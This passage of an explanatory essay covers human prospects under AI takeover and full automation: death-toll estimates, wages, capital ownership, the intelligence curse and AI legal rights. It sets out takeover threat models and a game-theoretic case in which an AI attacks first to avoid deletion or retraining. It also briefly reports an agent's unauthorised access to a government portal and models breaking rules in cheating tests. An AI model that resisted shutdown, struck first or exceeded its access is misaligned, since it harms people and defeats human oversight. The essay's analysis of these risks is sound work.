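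He relies more on the stranger possibility that some other civilisations might reward the AI for having kept humans alive. The AI might one day meet them, or might reason about what they would want without ever meeting them. If AI systems take such bargains seriously and nobody offers a larger reward for a different outcome, Greenblatt thinks it about 75% likely that this would be reason enough to spare people. I would put very little weight on that number, because it depends on the wishes of beings that nobody has observed, and some of them might reward the AI for something people would hate.

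### Why a takeover might leave survivors

An AI could also kill people to win. One that was only slightly more capable than humanity would have reason to fear sabotage, or a rival AI that people built to fight it. Greenblatt points out that successful coups are often bloodless, because killing provokes resistance and drives away allies. A critic replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI might have no use for one. Even so, an AI that could build up power quietly might have little to fear from people.

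Greenblatt adds up his guesses as follows. Given an AI takeover, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15%, through the struggle for power at about 5%, and through an AI that actively wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition, at 4%. That makes about 25% in total. In the other 75% of cases, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

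0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he has since become somewhat more pessimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to 35%.

Levin admires Greenblatt's work but expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, rather than some number in between. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, and the AI would then have to lose or remove the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this to air accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest. If AI took over, he expects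 about 89% of people would die.

An air crash is over in seconds and involves no strategy, so the comparison is loose, as Levin himself says. His point about resistance is stronger, but it assumes that people could still fight hard enough to give an AI reason to exterminate them. An AI with complete control might stop a rebellion without killing the rebels, much as prison guards can control inmates without executing them.

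Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its interests at all. He writes that when current systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or consciously malicious character. Such a system might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed it and sparing them required almost no sacrifice. If he is right, we can learn rather little about what an AI would do by working out how much it would give up to leave Earth its sunlight.

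## Would people still have an income when machines do the work?

Even if AI systems never attacked anyone, people would still have to pay for food and housing, which most households do mainly by working. If machines became better than people at every job, wages might collapse, or they might hold up because machines were used for more valuable work. People who owned enough property might also live on the income from it.

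### Why a better worker doesn't take every job

Suppose that in an hour a person can make 1 unit of software or provide 2 units of care, and an AI system can make 100 units of software or provide 50 units of care. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 units of software for each unit of care it provides, while the person gives up only half a unit. Because the person gives up less, economists say the person has a *comparative advantage* in care.

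Suppose the person and the AI's owner trade care for software, one unit for one. The person spends an hour on care and gets 2 units of software, twice what they could have made in that time. The owner gives 2 units of software for 2 units of care. The AI could have made 4 units of software in the time it would need to provide that care, so the owner gains too. The owner gains only because AI hours are scarce. If the AI had enough idle hours, it could provide the care without making any less software.

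In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) uses this reasoning to argue that people might keep good jobs even if AI outdid them at everything. In his example, an hour's appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000, and one with a human doctor is worth $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering instead, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient. Smith adds that a society with such good AI would be extremely rich, and that rich people readily pay $300 for a haircut.

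The argument only works if something limits AI without also limiting people. Smith thinks computing power is such a limit, since people don't run on chips, and chip factories roughly double in cost every four years. Energy is different because people and data centres both need it. The owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith said most readers had missed this condition, and he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

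### What an AI hour costs

Comparative advantage can determine which job a person should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this objection and adds that no law of economics ensures there are as many jobs as people who want one.

In the example, the person provides as much care in an hour as the AI does in one twenty-fifth of an hour. A customer who doesn't mind which of them provides the care won't pay more for the person's hour than for that much AI time. If demand from software firms raises the price of an AI hour to $500, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If an AI hour costs 10 cents, the person can earn at most 0.4 cents an hour, or $8 for a working year of 2,000 hours. That isn't enough to live on, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in care.

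Yet this tiny wage buys more software than before. When an hour of AI labour costs 10 cents, a unit of software costs 0.1 cents, so an hour of care work now buys 4 units. The wage is low only relative to the prices of things that cheap AI labour doesn't make cheap. For example, bread requires farmland and energy as well as labour, and other buyers may want both.

As AI hours multiply, owners have to move on to less and less valuable uses, so the price of an hour can fall. Smith argues that AI's abundance doesn't matter, because more AI makes society richer, so people want more from AI and the value of its best uses keeps rising. He is right that AI time will always have some other use, but that use can be worth less than the earlier ones. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell joked that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing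 power, could be read gloomily as the value of computation halving every 18 months.

Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although the world has far more computing power. That seems to favour Smith. But a worker's wage depends on how much of their work a rented chip can do, as well as on the rent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, if AI could do an hour's worth of human work for $20 now, the same work would cost 0.4 cents in a little over three years. However, Epoch AI measured this fall on tests of maths, science and games of skill, which don't cover physical work such as a nurse lifting patients.

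AI labor is still fairly scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the best AI agents at once. An agent running around the clock works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so these agents would equal roughly 140 to 720 million workers, compared with more than three billion human workers worldwide. The same chips could instead run billions of agents based on smaller, more efficient models.

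Firms might not hire people even at a wage of 0.4 cents. Patel suggested that machines would come to organise production around one another, working thousands of times faster than people and communicating in ways that people can't follow. Fitting a person into such a process would be expensive, and one slow or unreliable step could spoil the whole product.

### When land runs short

Matthew Barnett, who expects AI systems to prefer trade to war, is pessimistic about wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

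Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here L is labour (people plus the AI systems that can replace them), K is capital such as factories and railways, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output that one more worker adds.

People can build more AI systems and factories, but not more land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by 1,000⁻ᶜ, where c is the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources. If that share is 5%, the wage falls by about 29%. Technology would have to improve by about 41% to make up for this, which is a modest improvement for a world with a thousand times as many workers, many of them doing research.

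Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years after such AI arrives. But they could fall early if companies copied AI workers much faster than anyone could build the factories those workers needed. His pessimism is mostly about the long run, because technology can't improve for ever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more workers to the same amount of land lowers wages.

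For most of history before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations pushed wages down to what a family needed to survive. Wages couldn't stay lower for long, because people starved and labour became scarce again. AI would remove that floor. If a machine can do a person's work on less energy than the person needs, wages can fall to the machine's running cost and stay there. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He stresses that this is a forecast about wages, and that people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity instead.

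### A falling share of a growing economy

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most complete formal model of the question. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. He assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end.

He divides work into *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't. Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy, though people may still do some of it alongside them. This is consistent with comparative advantage, because when one trading partner is vastly bigger than the other, it makes both goods itself and so determines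 their prices.

In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Before advanced AI, people and machines multiply each other's output. Here they merely add to it. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace them, which is the same rule that gave one twenty-fifth of an AI hour in the example. People doing supplementary work can't earn more than this either, since it would then be worth automating their jobs.

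Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), where Q is the computing power of all computers and H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers. The share shrinks towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the computing power of the computers. If replacing a worker takes as much computing power as a brain has, labour's share would fall to 1% after Q had doubled 23 to 30 times. It might fall sooner, because a program may not need to do everything a brain does.

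Wages can stay good even as workers' share of income shrinks. Restrepo shows that in his model total wages are at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything the old way, they would earn their old wages, so a competitive market outside has to pay workers as a group at least as much. Individual workers can still lose badly, because their wages may drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with their skill could do.

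The proof requires labour and computing power to be the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland, it has to outbid the AI economy for that land. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even without that expansion, wages and rents together would still rise. However, the rents would go to landlords, so tenants might not benefit.

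Most of the disagreement about wages therefore comes from different assumptions about what limits the number of AIs. Smith's hopeful case depends on a lasting limit on computing power. In Restrepo's model, computing power grows for ever and no other resource runs short, so people keep their wages but lose their share of total income. Barnett assumes that AIs multiply until land and energy run short, at which point people lose their wages too. Legal limits on data centres, which Smith favours, could slow the fall in labour's share, but better programs would still reduce the computing power needed to replace a person.

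### Are people like horses?

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming until tractors replaced them all. A year earlier, in a passage quoted in *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that the past might be a poor guide because older machines had replaced human muscle, while computers were taking over the functions of the nervous system.

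Horses benefited from new technology for a long time. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). By 1960 it had about three million.

*Learning more from horse employment history* explains why railways hadn't done the same damage. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 the railway had left only one. But trains brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone in 1901 could reasonably have concluded from this record that machines create work for horses.

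Engines then gradually became good enough to do nearly everything a horse could. Early tractors were huge and couldn't work among growing crops, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

Comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. In the essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods in a day, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, since each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 ton-miles. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than what it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

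The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, and a reader asked why the cost of keeping a horse didn't fall along with the value of its work. The essay's author suggested that stabling, vets and the farmer's time had stayed expensive, and admitted that this weakens the comparison. AI might make nearly everything a person needs cheaper, including medical care and building work, and then even a low wage could buy a lot. Land is again the most likely exception.

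Leontief's timing was also poor. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but has mostly been far lower since. His critics, though, often rely on the kind of evidence that would have misled them about horses. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* takes the standard reassurance that fundamental economic principles will always leave useful tasks for workers and replaces the workers with horses, a version that would have sounded just as convincing a century ago.

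Brynjolfsson and McAfee have a better reply, which is that people, unlike horses, own all the private wealth in capitalist countries. People can also vote to share out the income from machines, and revolt if nobody listens. Alaskans voted two to one to set up a fund that pays residents part of the state's oil income, and in 2014 it paid each of them $1,884. Votes and revolts help only if governments still have to heed them. Property looks more dependable, as long as courts keep protecting it, but most people have very little.

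### Who would own the machines?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because wages are only one source of income (*Life after work*, 2025). They have an interest in saying so, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs. How well people could live on their investments would depend on how much they owned. According to Trammell and Patel in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the richest 1% of US households owned 54% of the public company shares held by households in 2023, and the poorer half owned 1%. They also report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

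Many poorer families own a home, but Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost uniquely useless in an automated economy, because it can't be used to make chips or robots and the very rich won't want to live in it. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might one day be valuable for solar panels.

Workers have received most of the income even though capital has always been concentrated. Trammell and Patel explain this using hammers as an example. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the people who can swing them earn more. If robots could swing the hammers, extra capital would stay useful without extra workers, and nearly all income would go to its owners. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with the people who are richest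 when this happens and who then save the most, or with their heirs. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with plentiful labour.

The same arithmetic could work against humans in general. Suppose that people and machine-run businesses start with equal wealth, and that both earn 20% a year. The businesses reinvest everything. People spend half of what they earn, so their wealth grows by 10% a year. After 50 years,

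human wealth has grown by 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

machine-run wealth has grown by 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100

People are 117 times richer than when they started, but they have only about 1.3% as much as the machine-run businesses. If machines can make more of everything people want, this is a wonderful outcome, though it is also what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

People's prospects look much worse if land and energy grow scarce. Total wealth in the example has grown about 4,600-fold. If the price of land rises as much, an acre costs 39 times as large a share of people's wealth as it did at the start. People who could once afford half of the land can now afford about 1.3% of it. On Earth, that would be an area roughly the size of Mexico, which couldn't feed eight billion people with today's farming methods. This is close to the future Moravec expected, in which robot industries price people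 out of existence. People who already owned farmland would be safe as long as they kept it.

Trammell and Patel think such scarcity may be a long way off. Only about 5% of the world's income now goes to natural resources, much less than in the distant past. They expect this share to approach 100% only if people or machines eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Trammell and Patel assume that people, mostly very rich ones, would own the faster-growing half. A reader of their essay objected that AI systems would probably own it instead, citing *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. That paper argues that when technology changes quickly, the most valuable companies are new ones that ordinary investors can't easily buy into, and that AI systems would know much better than people which ones to back. Trammell and Patel's figures give this argument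 some support, since the share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But AI systems can't currently own anything legally, so the objection holds only if the law changes or human owners no longer understand what they own.

### Work that people want from people

Customers may care who does the work. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer is paying for, as in teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Starbucks decided that trying to automate more of its coffee-making had been a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas for each shop and has brought back handwritten notes on cups.

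Imas points out that people buy different things as they get richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, because people can eat only so much and spent the money they saved on other things. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI makes factory goods nearly free, he expects people to spend the savings on services provided by other people.

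He and a colleague also asked people to bid on art prints. People bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-made one. The experiment suggests that people find something special in human work, but it doesn't show that they would pay a living wage for it. If a machine provided care for 0.4 cents an hour, a 44% markup would leave a human carer with less than a cent an hour. To earn $20 an hour, the carer would need customers willing to pay 5,000 times the machine's price for a human.

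Trammell doubts that human work would keep a large share of spending. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who predicts that once machines make everything, people will soon have enough yurts and yoghurt and will spend the rest of their money on singers. But the machines also brought things no Mongolian had thought of, such as air travel and antibiotics, and people today spend almost nothing on singers. AI would invent new things to buy much faster.

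Imas answered that singers are the wrong example, since care and education already make up a large part of the economy. Doctors now spend much of the day on paperwork. If AI did it, they could spend that time explaining diagnoses and comforting patients, and people might pay more for that part of the job. Imas expects labour's share of income to shrink but remain substantial. Neither can settle the question yet, because hardly anyone has measured how much extra people would pay for a human in each kind of job.

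Patel raised a problem that would remain even if Imas were right about what people want. When a barista buys something that machines made, the money leaves the human economy, and machines have no reason to spend it on coffee made by a human. If people spend half their income on one another's work, each dollar they receive from property supports another dollar of wages as it is spent and respent. If they spend a tenth, it supports only 11 cents. Either way, wages depend on how much property income people have. Working for one another could spread that income around, and it could matter a great deal to those who did it, but it couldn't replace owning property.

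Several readers of Imas's essay worried that if a few people owned nearly everything, the rest would have to compete to serve them. One reader called this feudal.

### What the labour market shows

American statistics show few signs of mass replacement so far. Imas told Patel in June that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab could barely detect any effect of AI on employment. The share of prime-age adults in work was higher than at any time except around 2000. Jobs for junior programmers were growing more slowly than before, while demand for senior programmers had, if anything, risen.

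Labour's share of income may have started to fall. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, has reached as much as 44% in American businesses outside farming. Capital's share of the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Restrepo's model predicts a rise of this kind, but a boom in profits could also cause one without machines replacing any workers. Imas noted that economists disagree about whether labour's share has really declined in recent decades or only appears to have because of accounting changes.

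Employment figures can also fail to show a slow decline. Imas told Patel that automating the work of American telephone operators took 20 years from 1920, although the technology already existed, and that many operators ended up in worse-paid jobs. Imas also warned that firms might lay people off just to appear to be keeping up with AI, so even a wave of layoffs would be hard to interpret.

These figures are compatible with both the hopeful and the gloomy forecasts. In Restrepo's model, total wages keep rising throughout the transition if computing power is what limits automation. But a decline could still come later, as it did for horses, whose numbers were near their peak when the first tractors went on sale.

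A clearer sign would be a product made entirely by machines that were themselves made entirely by machines. Trammell says no such product exists yet. Across the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics, about half of the value still goes to workers. Until one does exist, even factories full of robots will need paid workers somewhere in their supply chains.

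## Would law protect people whom the economy no longer needs?

If a company stops paying the dividends a family lives on, the family needs a judge to rule in its favour and someone to enforce the ruling, while a family on a state pension needs parliament to keep voting for the money. Hanson, Moravec and the economists who expect people to live on property or transfers all assume that someone will keep enforcing these rights after most people have stopped being useful. Whether that is likely depends on why governments enforce them now.

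### The intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people largely because the institutions needed them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) look for evidence in countries where the government already gets much of its money without its people's help.

Drago and Laine argue that governments look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their leaders' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, that reason would disappear. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree that most probably will, but they doubt that anyone would still have a reason to fund the schools.

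Governments have needed soldiers as well as taxpayers. Drago and Laine cite research on how weapons shaped ancient societies. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. If machines did the fighting, rulers could again do without most people.

Oil can have a similar effect on taxes. Countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine call the AI version the *intelligence curse*. They mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion in unmined minerals. The example is weak, because minerals bring in no money until they are mined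 and the country has been through long wars.

Their comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is better. Both countries had resource incomes of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

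Eibl and Hertog think rulers want to stay in power and keep as much of the money as they safely can, so they share it when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had good reason to buy support. Equatorial Guinea also shows that people can't count on getting help just because it would cost little. Basic health care would have taken little of the oil money, but the president's circle still didn't provide it.

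### Why Norway is different

Norway has invested its oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. It already had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched them. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

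Researchers also disagree about how general the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Bad government may instead cause dependence on oil by keeping other industries from developing.

If good institutions have to be in place before a windfall, today's democracies are fairly well placed, because they already have courts and elections. But Norway has always needed its people. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and serve in its army. Its experience is therefore good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, but much weaker evidence that a democracy would survive if its citizens had nothing to contribute.

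Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state knows its oil may run out, so it has some reason to develop other industries, and it needs people to run its ministries and police. AI doesn't run out, and it could do those jobs. AI could also remove the fear of revolt that made Oman's rulers generous, given good enough surveillance and armed drones.

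### People who stopped being needed

In 1791 the United States guaranteed the Cherokee their remaining land by treaty. Native nations were still valuable as trading partners and as allies against rival empires. By the 1830s those empires posed little threat, and settlers in Georgia wanted the land for cotton and gold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling. The federal government then made a new treaty with a small faction that had no authority to sign for the nation. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

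The settlers wanted what the Cherokee owned and had little use for their work, and machines might one day regard humans the same way. The treaty was also separate from the laws that settlers used among themselves. Hanson thinks a shared legal system would protect people better than a special treaty. The Dawes Act of 1887 offers a test of this, because it divided tribal land into private plots of the kind other Americans owned. Native landholdings then fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. The government sold off land that it called surplus, and many owners sold their plots, lost them over unpaid taxes or fell victim to fraud. People with little income can lose their property even if property rights are never abolished, especially when buyers understand the system much better than they do.

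But humans would start from a far stronger position than the Cherokee. Most Native Americans couldn't vote in 1887, while humans today have all the votes and control all the courts and armies.

Pensioners and disabled people are more hopeful cases. Many people with severe disabilities never earn a wage, yet rich democracies pay them an income and forbid employers and shops to discriminate against them. Younger voters have a reason to support such protections, because they expect to grow old and could become disabled. But these protections can fail. In 1940 and 1941, German doctors murdered about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes, after years of propaganda about what such people cost the nation. Relatives and clergy protested, and Hitler halted the official programme, but doctors went on killing patients less openly.

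Disabled people's best defence has often been other people who had some power and cared about them. If humans still ran the government and the AI companies, everyone else would have friends and relatives among those in power, though perhaps not many. If machines were in charge, people would have that defence only if alignment had worked.

Europe's former aristocracies are the closest precedent for the future Hanson hopes for, in which humans live on old wealth while others run the world. English landowners lost most of their political power, but the Grosvenor family still owns large parts of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. The businessmen who displaced the landowners also owned property, bought estates and married into titled families, so they had good reason to preserve property law. Even so, they taxed inheritance at up to 80% on the largest estates after the Second World War. In Russia,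 the people who took power in 1917 had no stake in the old law and confiscated the landowners' estates without compensation. AI systems might resemble either group, depending on whether they owned property under the same rules as humans.

For people living on transfers, Japan's samurai are probably a better guide. They received hereditary stipends for military service, but the government no longer needed that service after it introduced conscription in 1873. Three years later, it made them exchange the stipends for government bonds, and inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, but the conscript army that had replaced them defeated them. The government had compensated the samurai, but it set the terms, and they could no longer do much about it. Many found new careers as officials, teachers or police officers, an option that people would not have if AI had replaced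 them at everything.

### Giving machines something to lose

Law might protect humans better if machines depended on it too. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops in detail Salib's case for letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue.

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals, that can anticipate what humans will do, and that are very roughly as powerful as humanity. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals match the developer's by 40%, the developer gains by replacing it with one whose goals match by 80%. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein use made-up scores to show how good each outcome is for each side, and they count shutting the AI down or retraining it as an attack by humans.

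| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against an attacker it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects humans to delete it.

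A law against deleting AI systems might not help either. Suppose humans could still make the AI work for them but had to treat it better, so that the AI scored 1,500 and humans scored 3,500. The AI would obey, since fighting back would get it only 1,000. Humans would keep it working, since leaving it alone would get them only 3,000. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide, which is too little to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AI would also doubt that the law would last, because whatever it gained from the law, humans would lose.

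Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 points from each trade, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. A single contract to keep the peace would be useless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce millions of small contracts, and together these give both sides a reason not to fight.

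Some evidence from human conflicts supports them. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less violence between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein also describe a case that counts against them, the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated everything they owned. Foreigners then became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants, because they couldn't recover a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. The persecution continued even though it badly damaged the economy.

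### What the game leaves out

Contract rights make peace possible in this model but don't guarantee it. A side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking, so peace depends on each side trusting the other to trade.

The model also assumes that both sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein say that impatience would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only of slight impatience. Suppose each side counts a gain as worth 1% less for every trade it has to wait. Then even an endless series of trades is worth only

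3 / 0.01 = 300

which is far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Trade wins only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The scores are invented, so these figures don't show that trade would fail. They do show that the result depends on how much the two sides gain from each trade and how confident they are about the future. An AI that expected humans to repeal its rights next year would have good reason to be impatient.

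Nor can either side know in advance when the trading will end, since a known end would bring back the temptation to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the proposal's most serious limit, which is that humans must have something to sell. AI systems might buy land or computers from people for a while, but after that the peace depends on human work being worth something to them. Like Smith, they hope that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable. This requires AI to be short of something that people don't use up, such as chips. If AI were short of energy instead, it would do better to seize the power stations than to hire people. The proposal therefore offers little protection to people who are no longer useful to AI systems.

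### AI systems that own things

Even if everyone obeyed the law, AI systems with property might also become much richer than people just by saving more of their income. Salib and Goldstein would therefore refuse AI systems some rights that humans have. An AI would not be allowed to copy itself freely, because copying is so easy that AI systems could soon greatly outnumber people. It would also have no right to improve itself, and no general right to privacy, because it could use privacy to hide new abilities.

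Salib and Goldstein are undecided about political rights for AI systems. Foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts even though they can't vote, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because that would drive away useful business. But wealth can buy political influence without a vote. Since 2010, the Supreme Court has allowed American companies to spend as much as they like on their own election advertising. Rich AI systems could hire lobbyists, and might start by asking for the rights that Salib and Goldstein want to refuse them.

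Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would also make AI systems easier to govern, because a fine is useful only against a system that has savings and plans for using them. This is a good reason to give AI systems some property, but a poor reason to let them keep accumulating it, since fines work only while the courts are stronger than the defendant.

Pope Leo XIV has a different objection. On 30 October 2026, he told AI scientists at the Vatican that machines are tools, not persons, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who had suffered harm "to confront a faceless entity".

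This could easily happen. When an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian government at least knew which company to hold responsible. If the agent had been a legal person with modest savings, OpenAI might have told the government to sue the agent. Company law already lets some owners escape liability by putting a risky business into a company with few assets. Legislators could prevent this for AI by requiring AI systems to carry insurance and also keeping their developers liable. The Pope's warning is therefore a strong argument against replacing human liability with AI liability, but a weaker one against adding AI liability to human liability.

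### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Legislators could also give AI systems legal duties without giving them property. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should refuse any order that would break important laws, such as core constitutional and criminal law. Within those limits, they would be loyal to whoever they worked for.

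If a president ordered soldiers to arrest the judges who had ruled against him, human soldiers might refuse, but machines would refuse only if someone had designed them to. The proposal would therefore replace one of the protections that people would lose if machines took over the army and the civil service. Moravec's robot companies needed special software to obey the law, but today's language models can read a statute as written and often work out how it applies to an unusual case.

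But a system can understand a law and still break it. In the cheating tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, some models broke a rule they understood. Like Moravec's plan, this one works only if developers can solve enough of the alignment problem to make systems obey reliably.

Law-following AI would also enforce bad laws. Law-following officials in Georgia would have accepted the Supreme Court's ruling in 1832, but such officials would also have carried out the Dawes Act. If a legislature lawfully abolished pensions, law-following AI would stop the payments. The proposal defends against coups and illegal seizures of property, and it protects people for longest where the constitution makes their rights hard to repeal.

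### Taxing AI while voters still matter

If governments will care less about people once they no longer need them, people should get what they can into law before then. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make this argument for a tax on the use of AI. They also compare AI with oil, but they claim that most people in states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

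They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing work:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% when capital gets 40% of income and under 10% when capital gets 90%. In the latter case, a government that relied on income tax would have to find another source of money or cut its spending drastically.

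Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge developers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a tax to that price, perhaps 10 cents on $1 worth of tokens. The customer's country would collect the tax, which would help the many countries that have no leading AI company. Companies would also find it harder to avoid the tax by moving their computers abroad.

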